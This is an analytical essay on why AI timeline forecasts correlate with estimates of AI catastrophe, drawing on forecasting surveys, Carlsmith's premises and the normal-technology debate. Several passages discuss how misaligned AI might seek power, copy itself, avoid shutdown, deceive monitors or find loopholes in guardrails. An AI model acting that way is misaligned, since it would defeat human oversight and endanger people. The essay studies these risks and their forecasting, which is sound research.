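High returns to intelligence make catastrophe more likely. An AI with goals that conflict with people's can do serious harm only if it can overcome their resistance. If returns are high, it probably can, and people are unlikely to get a second chance to correct it. Otherwise, its first attempts will probably fail, and people can shut it down and learn from what happened.

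An invented example shows how much this matters. If there is a 40% chance that AGI has such goals, and high returns give it a 75% chance of then succeeding, the conditional risk is 30%. If low returns cut the chance of success to 7.5%, the conditional risk falls to 3%, although AGI is just as likely to have bad goals.

The belief that intelligence can achieve a great deal supports a high estimate of catastrophe only when combined with the premise about AI's goals. Yudkowsky says that a rapid rise to superintelligence need not be bad, and that higher returns mainly make the outcome depend more on what people do beforehand. Someone who is confident that AI will share human values could believe in very high returns and expect a wonderful future.

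Thorstad thinks that without "cognitive superpowers" the argument for catastrophe becomes much harder to make. Joseph Carlsmith's version relies on more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, making money, influencing people and getting weapons. Thorstad replies that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. This reply is strongest against claims of extinction, because an AI would need much less power to kill a tenth of humanity, the threshold for catastrophe in the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys.

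### From returns to a date

The belief that intelligence can achieve a great deal supports short timelines less directly and less strongly than it supports high estimates of catastrophe. If the belief is true, AGI is worth more, and companies should spend more to get it. But the date depends on what investors believe, not on what the forecaster believes. Investors also care about profit, which could be large even if AI never became able to defeat an army. And extra spending brings AGI forward only a little. In the earlier example, where the computation companies use grows fourfold each year, an immediate tenfold increase brings AGI forward by about 1.7 years.

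High returns to intelligence would also make AI a better researcher, which would strengthen the software loop. This requires high returns only in AI research, where companies can test ideas cheaply, and returns there could be high even if they stay low in medicine or politics.

Believing that intelligence can achieve a great deal doesn't imply that AGI is easy to build. Yudkowsky, who was confident of high returns to intelligence in 2013, wrote of AGI's date, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" His median date was 45 years earlier than Carl Shulman's, and the two were trying to find out why. Byrnes also believes in very high returns. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that AGIs could wipe out humanity and run the world themselves after very little preparation, partly because enough chips may already exist to run hundreds of millions of them. Yet he expects AGI later than most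 of his colleagues do.

The table below compares two people who differ only in how likely they think high returns are. It uses the conditional risks of 30% and 3%, and assumes that AGI has a 55% chance of arriving early if returns are high and 50% if they are low. It also assumes that AGI is certain to arrive eventually and that early arrival adds no danger of its own.

| | 80% sure that returns are high | 20% sure that returns are high |
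|---|---|---|
| Chance of early AGI | 54% | 51% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 24.6% | 8.4% |

They differ by 3 points on the chance of early AGI and by 16 on risk. If a group were split equally between them, and other disagreements gave its estimates of the chance of early AGI a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation between timelines and risk estimates would be about 0.07, compared with about 0.25 among the summit's attendees. Belief in high returns could therefore explain much of the disagreement about risk but almost none of the correlation between risk estimates and timelines.

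Beliefs about how much intelligence can achieve could change how much timelines matter. Having fewer years to prepare is a much more serious problem if AGI could overpower humanity than if it couldn't. Any direct effect of short timelines on estimates of catastrophe should then appear mostly among people who think intelligence can achieve a great deal, and a survey that pools all respondents would understate the effect for that group.

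The clearest example of this would be someone who expects AGI by about 2030 but doubts that it could overpower humanity, and so has a short timeline and a low conditional risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, come close, since they take AI's power to transform society seriously and still expect human institutions to set the pace, but they give no date for AGI. To find such people, a survey would need questions about the date, the risk, and whether an AI more capable than any person could take control against determined human opposition.

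## Does the difference lie in how people reason about the future?

Two people who know the same facts about AI may give very different forecasts because they reason differently. One may reason from first principles, starting with a model of how something works and following it to a conclusion, often through several steps. The other may use a reference class, starting with how often similar things have happened before. One person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 can be hundreds of times the other's.

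### One question, two methods

Someone reasoning from first principles splits the question into steps and estimates the chance of each, supposing that the earlier ones have happened. With invented numbers, the steps might be:

1. By 2100, people build AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything: 85%.
2. Its goals conflict with human survival: 40%.
3. It can overcome people's resistance: 60%.
4. It kills everyone before 2100, deliberately or as a side effect: 50%.

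Multiplying these probabilities gives about 10%. Each one depends on arguments about AI, such as those about reward functions and chimpanzees, because nobody has seen these events happen.

Someone using a reference class might instead ask how long the world has gone without an extinction. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this in the 18th century. If something could have happened in any of the past *n* years but never did, and nothing else is known about how likely it is, the chance that it happens in the next *m* years is:

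m / (n + m + 1)

Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, so the chance of extinction in the 74 years before 2100 is 74 ÷ 300,075, or 0.025%. That covers every cause, so AI's share would be smaller. Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI for about 70 years, since a workshop in 1956. The same calculation gives AGI an 11% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 51% chance by 2100, with a median date of 2097.

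This forecaster therefore expects AGI to arrive late and thinks extinction is very unlikely, without having an opinion about how intelligence works. Sudden change and extinction are both rare in the historical record, so relying on that record could cause both long timelines and low risk estimates.

Real forecasters don't apply Laplace's rule so mechanically. Applied that way, the rule counts the 70 years of AI research as 70 identical failures, even though AI now proves major theorems.

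### Which past events are similar?

The answer also depends on which events the forecaster counts. None of those 300,000 years contained advanced AI, and only a species that had survived could look back on such a record. A forecaster could instead count the arrivals of a more intelligent species. After humans reached new continents, many of the large mammals there died out. Someone who compares AI to those humans starts with a high risk estimate, and has as much historical support as someone who compares it to electricity. But the comparison gives no evidence about when AGI will arrive, so it raises the estimated risk of catastrophe if AGI is built without shortening the timeline.

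It doesn't show how large the risk is either, since most species have survived living alongside humans. One forecaster who doubted that AI would cause extinction pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but don't try to wipe them all out.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no reference class is suitable for estimating the chance that people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed, but animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents provide no comparable basis for estimating AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject first-principles estimates, because nobody has a reliable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. They conclude that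 governments shouldn't base policy on either kind of estimate.

That is a stronger case against precise numbers than against forecasting altogether. A May 2026 brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of someone who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six, but it can't be zero.

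### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI risk. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all of them had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

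The institute asked the sceptics to read the case for AI risk and invited specialists to answer their questions. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, report these median forecasts:

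| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| People develop "powerful AI" by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

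An existential catastrophe here means extinction or a collapse so deep that humanity doesn't recover for a million years. "Powerful AI" means AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains, a level close to AGI.

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release, so even the small fall from 25% to 20% was not mainly due to the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap either, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

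The groups' expectations about AGI this century don't explain the gap at all. Dividing each final risk estimate by the chance of powerful AI gives a conditional risk of about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. (The forecasts don't show whether one group expected powerful AI much earlier within the century.)

The sceptics expected a large gap between powerful AI and AI that could dominate people. They thought many important tasks would still need humans, as driving did long after the first self-driving cars, and that robots would develop more slowly than software. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Three of the 11 sceptics thought AI would never displace humans.

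The deadline therefore matters a great deal. The researchers also asked about a broader set of harms, including extinction, the death of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The table gives the median chance that AI would cause at least one of these harms in each period.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
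| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The groups nearly agree on how likely these harms are over a thousand years, so most of their disagreement over the harms by 2100 is about timing. But the date that matters is when AI overtakes humanity, which the sceptics expect centuries after AGI. A survey that asked only when AGI would arrive would miss this link between timelines and risk.

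Timing explains less of the disagreement about extinction. The concerned group estimated a 12% chance that AI will intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the sceptics estimated 0.02%. Sceptics agreed that an AI could develop goals that led it to kill everyone, but saw no compelling reason to expect those goals rather than the many others it might have.

### Looking for a question that would settle it

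The participants and researchers proposed about 250 "cruxes", events that might happen by 2030 and would change people's risk estimates. One of the best was METR or a similar group finding that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

A concerned participant with the alias Riley put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, and would raise this to 35% if METR found such abilities by 2030 or lower it to 24% if it didn't. The sceptic Flint would move only from 1.1% to 1.3% after a positive finding. For the median pair of opponents, the researchers expected learning the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

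Participants also disagreed about what fast progress would imply. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten of the 22 would raise their risk estimate, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, since they would have survived it.

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the disagreement to deeper differences in worldview. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust arguments with many steps. The concerned group thought the past was a poor guide to something so new. Everyone agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether it is more extraordinary to claim that AI will kill everyone or that people will live safely alongside something smarter than themselves.

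This fits the idea that habits of reasoning drive the estimates, but the study can't show how much. The researchers inferred the two styles from participants' comments and did not measure them separately. They also chose participants because they disagreed about risk, and the groups differed in profession and social circle as well as in reasoning style. Each group said it would learn a lot if its own peers changed their minds. The forecasts may also be fragile. On one question, about a series of increasingly deadly AI accidents, the concerned group's answers suggested much higher risk when they had ten minutes to think, but lower risk when they had an hour.

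### Taking a long argument one step at a time

Teshi (an alias), a concerned participant, said that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people list the things that must go right for it to survive. If extinction requires five independent events that each have a 50% chance, its probability is about 3%, but if survival requires five such events, the probability of extinction is about 97%. Multiplying the steps makes whichever outcome requires them look unlikely, so the two groups disagree about which outcome requires a series of events.

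One reply to people who distrust long arguments is that they can assess each step separately. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had split the case for catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six premises, and the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to estimate each. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, compares their answers with his own:

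| Premise, given the ones before it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build advanced AI that plans and acts | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Aligning it is much harder than building attractive but misaligned AI | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these AIs seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until people permanently lose power | 40% | 5% |
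| That counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **All six multiplied** | **5%** | **0.2%** |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the first three premises. They expected advanced AI sooner and thought alignment was harder, and their probabilities for these premises multiply to 42%, against Carlsmith's 21%. Their lower overall estimate comes entirely from the last three premises, where their probabilities multiply to about 0.5%, against his 25%. Most of that gap concerns whether people could contain an AI that had begun to cause serious harm. (Carlsmith regards the sixth premise as largely a question of ethics.) This pattern suggests that a general doubt about long arguments doesn't explain the superforecasters' lower estimate.

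Splitting the question into steps also lowered the superforecasters' estimate. When they estimated the overall risk directly, they said 1%, five times the product of their estimates for each step. Multiplying the steps can give too low a figure because people often forget that later steps are more likely if the earlier ones have happened, or avoid giving any single step a probability near 100%. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland objects that Carlsmith's framing may lead readers to underestimate the risk. He would prefer to ask what it takes to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

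### Which method has the better record?

The tournament from which the institute recruited its sceptics provides some evidence. From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, and 38 of these had known answers by mid-2025. The institute published the results in September 2025 in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

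Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field 24.6%. The biggest surprise was that AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, and their median forecasts for when it would happen were 2035 and 2030.

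But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts overestimated it by more. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Expecting rapid change therefore made forecasts more accurate on one subject and less accurate on the other. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

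The typical member of each group did no better than a simple program that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. That seems to favour reasoning from reference classes, though many of the questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly, which suit such programs. The choice of reference class also matters a lot. Assuming no change and extending a trend are both ways of reasoning from the past, but extending the trend in METR's time horizons gives a short timeline.

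Forecasters have since moved in that direction. Between April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question it had asked its panel in summer 2025, about how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters raised their average by 0.39, to 7.89, and experts by 0.20, to 8.06. Most individuals moved by less than a point, and 11% lowered their forecast by more than a point.

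If AGI arrives this century, the superforecasters' median date for it is now 2047, three years before the experts'. Both groups may still be too cautious. They expected the longest task AI could complete 80% of the time to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, but a model had already reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium Prize problems by 2040, and this happened in about a year.

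These errors are a good reason to shorten a timeline, but they are little evidence of who is right about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their long-term risk estimates. Questions about test scores don't help much in predicting whether an AI's goals will match people's or whether governments will respond well.

A track record also reveals little about errors on rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. They estimate that it would take around 100 million forecasts, scored by a common method, to tell with 95% confidence which is better. This assumes the two forecasters predict different events. If both predicted the same events, roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, because luck would affect both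 scores alike. Even then, 38 questions can't distinguish someone who puts the risk at 0.01% from someone who puts it at 1%.

### Engineering and philosophy

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt describes a similar divide among people who work on AI safety. In *More Is Different for AI* (2022), he calls one approach Engineering, which starts from problems in existing systems and expects some of them to get worse. He calls the other Philosophy, which uses thought experiments about very advanced systems, even if nothing like them exists yet. Steinhardt started mostly on the Engineering side but decided that neither approach was satisfactory alone.

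Steinhardt's main reason was the history of machine learning. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), he argues that systems have often gained new kinds of ability as they grew larger. He concludes that this record is an empirical reason to expect more surprises, including failures that no current system shows, and so to pay attention to thought experiments. A commenter objected that all this evidence came from Engineering, and asked whether Philosophy had ever predicted anything better. Steinhardt replied that the two have different strengths. He thought machine learning researchers typically relied 95% on empirical evidence and 5% on philosophy, and recommended something closer to equal weights.

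The weight a forecaster gives each method matters much more for risk than for timelines. In the example at the start of this section, the first-principles forecaster put AGI by 2100 at 85% and extinction at 10%, compared with 51% and 0.025% for the one who used Laplace's rule. Weighting the two methods equally puts extinction at about 5%. Even a 5% weight on first principles puts it at about 0.5%, which is 20 times the second forecaster's estimate, while the chance of AGI by 2100 rises only from 51% to 53%. How much a person trusts long arguments can therefore greatly change their estimate of the risk but barely change their estimate of the chance of AGI this century.

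## Why do some people expect AI to be both slow and manageable?

Some people expect AI to be slow and manageable because they distrust long arguments, but others have different reasons. Deep-learning sceptics think current methods lack something that general intelligence requires. Narayanan and Kapoor, who view AI as a normal technology, think reliability, adoption and institutions will determine how quickly AI has effects, however fast the methods improve.

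People often confuse these positions, but news should affect them differently. An impressive new result should worry someone who is sceptical about methods. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, and that a disappointing product shouldn't make anyone adopt it.

### What the sceptics think is missing

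The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. In 2024 he estimated that a large model was trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. He estimated that a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours, taking in perhaps 20 million bytes a second through the eyes, has received about 10¹⁵ bytes, some fifty times as much. LeCun concludes that AI must learn how the world works from something richer than text, such as video.

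The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks fail on cases unlike their training data and need to be combined with older kinds of AI that manipulate explicit symbols and rules. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029.

François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. He created ARC, a widely used set of puzzles that each require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Early language models did very badly on ARC, but OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% in December 2024. Chollet accepted that reasoning models could adapt to new problems to some degree, and in 2025 he shortened his AGI timeline from about ten years to about five.

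None of these dates is very late. LeCun wrote in October 2024 that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, and added that he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't really disagree about this. His forecast and Chollet's were both close to the median date at the 2026 AI safety summit, 2033, though each had a somewhat different milestone in mind. Someone who doubts today's methods may still expect researchers to find better ones soon.

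### Postponing a risk and reducing it

If AGI needs a new idea, that delays it without making it safer. To use invented numbers, a sceptic might think researchers have a 3% chance of finding that idea each year, while a believer in current methods expects AGI sooner. Both put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if AGI is built. A third person expects AGI as early as the believer does but puts that risk at 2%, because they expect slow adoption and good controls.

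| | Chance of AGI by 2035 | Conditional risk | Risk by 2035 | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer in current methods | 90% | 20% | 18% | 20% |
| Sceptic about methods | 24% | 20% | 5% | 18% |
| Expects slow adoption and good controls | 90% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The sceptic is less worried than the believer about catastrophe by 2035, but nearly as worried about catastrophe by 2100. If somebody found the missing idea in 2030, the sceptic's estimate for 2035 would quickly rise towards 20%. The extra years reduce the risk only if people use them to prepare.

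LeCun avoids this problem by separately claiming that people can design future systems to be safe. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes an AI that predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the ones with the lowest cost. Training can't alter some of these costs, and he calls the fixed ones guardrails. A household robot, for example, might have a built-in cost for waving its arms near people while it holds a knife.

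If that works, advanced AI is less likely to cause a catastrophe once it is built, so the sceptic's future doesn't depend on delay to be safe. LeCun thinks engineers will improve guardrails gradually, as they did with jet engines. Byrnes also doubts that language models will reach superintelligence, but he fears this kind of replacement for them, because he expects a capable planner to find loopholes in hand-written goals. LeCun is almost entirely calm and Byrnes expects disaster, so doubting language models doesn't settle how risky AI is.

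Marcus doesn't conclude that the risk is low. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and he thinks the wide use of unreliable AI is already dangerous.

### Slow adoption and ordinary controls

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new methods from the building of products, and both from the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. Factory owners who installed electric power, for example, saw little benefit for decades, because the gains came only when they redesigned the whole factory around production lines and retrained their workers. Nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, electricity had barely affected productivity statistics.

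They also describe a gap between what AI can do and what it can do reliably. AlphaZero needed only hours to teach itself chess because its mistakes did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but this took more than two decades because each round of driving had to be safe enough for real roads. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also unwritten, so an AI would have to learn it on the job, one workplace at a time.

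If AI spreads this slowly, people have time to notice problems. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and steals them. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it a more important job. They expect people to let a system make consequential decisions only after it has behaved well in less consequential ones.

People who expect AI to be manageable also point to ordinary engineering controls, such as giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring what it does, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a limit. On this view, control does not depend on the AI having good goals.

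Their other defence is resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show a model whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they would rely on email filters and secure browsers instead of trying to build a model that nobody can misuse. They also want powerful AI to be widely available to defenders, including through models with public weights, and admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, if one were possible.

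Slowness alone doesn't produce resilience, however. A later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute defends resilience as an alternative to extraordinary government powers, but has to explain why governments have been reluctant to invest in it. The low risk in the third row of the table therefore combines a prediction about AI with a hope that governments will invest in resilience.

*A guide* points out that the argument about economic effects and the argument about safety hardly overlap, so a person can accept one and reject the other. Someone could expect offices and hospitals to change slowly but still give a high estimate of catastrophe, because they doubt that circuit breakers would contain a system cleverer than its operators. The normal-technology view therefore links long timelines with low risk only for people who accept both arguments.

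### The advances of 2026

LeCun argued in 2023 that language models were doomed by accumulating errors. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong and mistakes can't be undone, an answer of 1,000 steps has about a 0.004% chance of being right. But Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis had about 17 million lines, all of which passed a computer check. The calculation leaves out that models now check and repair their work as they go. METR's finding that models complete increasingly long tasks also counts against LeCun's argument.

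Marcus could reply that the proof relied on Lean, a symbolic system that catches errors, and so used the combination he recommends. That may be right, but companies already have this combination, so the need for it is no longer a reason to expect a long delay. LeCun could reply that a proof shows nothing about folding laundry. That supports his claim about the physical world better than it supports a long timeline, because a system could automate much of AI research without handling physical objects.

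The same results are weaker evidence against the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who already expected AI to excel wherever success is easy to check. Kapoor and colleagues restated that view in November 2026, when they announced a research organisation called STABL. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously both AI's power to transform society and the bottlenecks that slow it. They think many AI executives take only the power seriously, as do many of the industry's fiercest critics, who want to slow the technology down because they assume nothing else could restrain it. Others, in their view, take only the bottlenecks seriously and try to protect existing professions from change.

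The emphasis has shifted since 2025. In the original essay, they discussed self-improving AI only briefly and considered a gradual increase in automation more likely. Measuring progress towards self-improving AI is now the first item on their research agenda. They also write that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change", whereas in 2025 they stressed that staying in control of AI would need no drastic policies. The statements are compatible, since one is about reforming institutions and the other about restricting AI, but the newer one sounds much less reassuring.

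Their evidence for a slower pace is what they call a growing chasm between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Kapoor's team took the research questions from two papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference, and gave an AI system built on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of computing credit to write its own paper on each. The researchers who wrote the original papers scored one of the AI's papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1, according to a *Nature* report that Huxiu published in Chinese as *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026). The system ran hundreds of experiments competently and caught its own fabrications, but it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when a method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently. It also left much of its time and money unused.

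Two papers are a small sample, and the judges may have preferred their own approach. Anthropic has since released stronger models. But other tests have had similar results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one in a paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gains, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions.

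The gap is less clear-cut than this suggests. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Engineers can presumably test such code, so AI can still struggle with checkable work. Hall and Myers also mention other analyses in which AI's judgement about experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert baseline. If that is right, the gap may close within a few years, leaving adoption and institutions as the main things slowing AI down.

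### Common ground with the authors of *AI 2027*

In July 2025, a few of the people behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* looked for a strong disagreement about the near term at a two-day workshop and found none. The joint statement that followed in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, says that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply.

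Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. They don't expect this, because they think such a system could come only from years of real-world feedback, not from a laboratory. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the *AI 2027* authors, had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively at the time.

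On the normal-technology view, the belief that powerful AI needs slow feedback from the world supports both a late date and a low risk. News that strong AGI is close would therefore be evidence against that belief, and someone who based a low estimate of conditional risk on Narayanan and Kapoor's view should then raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point in *A guide*, where they write that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

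In the statement, both teams also expected that AIs would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which looks less likely now than when they wrote it. Alpöge did steer Claude for months, so the forecast may still hold for now because it specifies "independently", but it could well fail within the next two years. Since both teams made the forecast, its failure would not show which of them is right about what follows.

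### AI that installs itself

The comparison with electric factories assumes that people do the reorganising. A sufficiently able AI could read a company's records, ask its staff questions, write the missing software and train its own users. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* team, argues that something like this has begun, because chatbots resemble human assistants closely enough that workers adopt them without waiting for their employers. One survey found 76% of doctors using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The team expects the boldest users to determine how fast AI spreads, rather than the cautious hospitals that Narayanan and Kapoor study.

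They also doubt that learning from the world has to be slow. A teenager learns to drive in a few months of occasional practice, so work on self-driving cars may have taken two decades because those systems learned inefficiently.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can have access to AI without using it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

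Those figures are old and describe much weaker systems, so they can't show how fast an AI that did its own integration would spread. Laws, liability and clinical trials would still slow it down, however capable it was. But Kapoor and colleagues want to ease some of these bottlenecks, for example by finding faster ways to test drugs. If they succeed, part of the delay their view relies on will disappear, though presumably in places where society has decided that is acceptable.

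### Harm before wide adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it, so the speed of development matters less. The AI Futures Project answers that the adopters who matter most are the AI companies themselves, governments and the military. AI companies are lightly regulated, good at using AI, and keen to automate their own research. That research could produce a dangerous system while most offices were still deciding whether to adopt older models. "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, explicitly leaves out military use, so it doesn't address that part of the objection.

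A company that uses AI internally is still deploying it, so the same controls could apply there. Whether they would be enough depends on how capable the system is. The AI Futures Project compares them to ordinary computer security, which stops most criminals but not a national intelligence agency that is targeting you. Agencies facing that kind of opponent also worry about their own staff's loyalty, which is like worrying about an AI's goals. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and note that developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AIs to monitor it.

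They also disagree about what to do while nobody knows who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning the true risk might be zero and research could show this. They compare it to an asteroid that was briefly estimated to have a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled out an impact. The AI Futures Project replies that predictions of a COVID pandemic also rested on unproven assumptions in early March 2020, and that people should not act as if they were safe just because they are very unsure.

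In a joint statement, though, the two teams agree on the narrower point that rapid improvement hidden inside a company would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. They ask companies to publish their latest capability trends, safety incidents and methods of control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such rapid improvement will happen, but they want governments to be able to see it if it does.

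## Could shared communities produce the link by themselves?

People could have both short timelines and high risk estimates because the people around them do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that members of one community typically give early AGI a 70% chance and catastrophe a 30% chance, while members of another give them 30% and 5%. Within each community, the two estimates vary independently around those figures, with standard deviations of 20 points for timelines and 12 for risk. Knowing a member's timeline would not help predict their risk estimate within either community, but a survey that drew equally on both would find a correlation of about 0.5.

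Members of a community might come to share views by deferring to the same few thinkers or reading the same texts. The community might also attract people who already held both views, or a general sense of doom might affect every answer its members give.

### How a hundred people can carry the evidence of two

In an information cascade, people rationally ignore what they privately know and follow those who went before them. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that a cascade can start from little evidence.

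In a simple model, people take turns saying whether AGI will arrive before some date. At the start, yes and no are equally likely to be right, and each person has a private hunch that is right 70% of the time. Everyone hears the earlier answers but not the hunches behind them.

The first person follows their hunch and says yes. If the second person's hunch is also yes, they agree. If it is no, the two hunches cancel out, so the second person tosses a coin. The second yes is therefore weaker evidence than the first. If yes is correct, the second person says yes 85% of the time (70% plus half of 30%), and if no is correct, 65% of the time (30% plus half of 70%). After two yeses, the odds are 7/3 × 85/65, or about 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%.

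If the third person's hunch is no, that multiplies the odds of yes by 3/7 and leaves its probability at 57%, so they should still say yes. They would have said yes whatever their hunch was, so the fourth person learns nothing from their answer and is in the same position. After a hundred people have said yes, the probability of yes is still 75%.

If all hundred people had announced their hunches, the majority would have been wrong less than 0.01% of the time. In the cascade, the group settles on the wrong answer about 25% of the time, hardly better than the 30% error rate of one person alone.

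A respected leader can make this worse. Suppose everyone else's hunches are right 70% of the time. If the first person is right 71% of the time and everyone knows it, the second should follow them even against a contrary hunch, so the whole group repeats one person's opinion. If the first person is right only 69% of the time, the second should trust their own hunch when the two conflict, so two matching answers are 84% likely to be right.

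People in real debates about AI reveal more than this, because they publish their reasons and give probabilities instead of a yes or no. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a group that can see earlier people's evidence, not just their choices, will eventually correct a mistake. But a stated probability helps only if listeners know how much of it is the speaker's own opinion.

### Deferring to the same few people

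Sam Clarke suspected in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) that few people who quoted a timeline had worked it out themselves. They might be treating each other's timelines as independent evidence when all of those timelines came from the same ten or so people.

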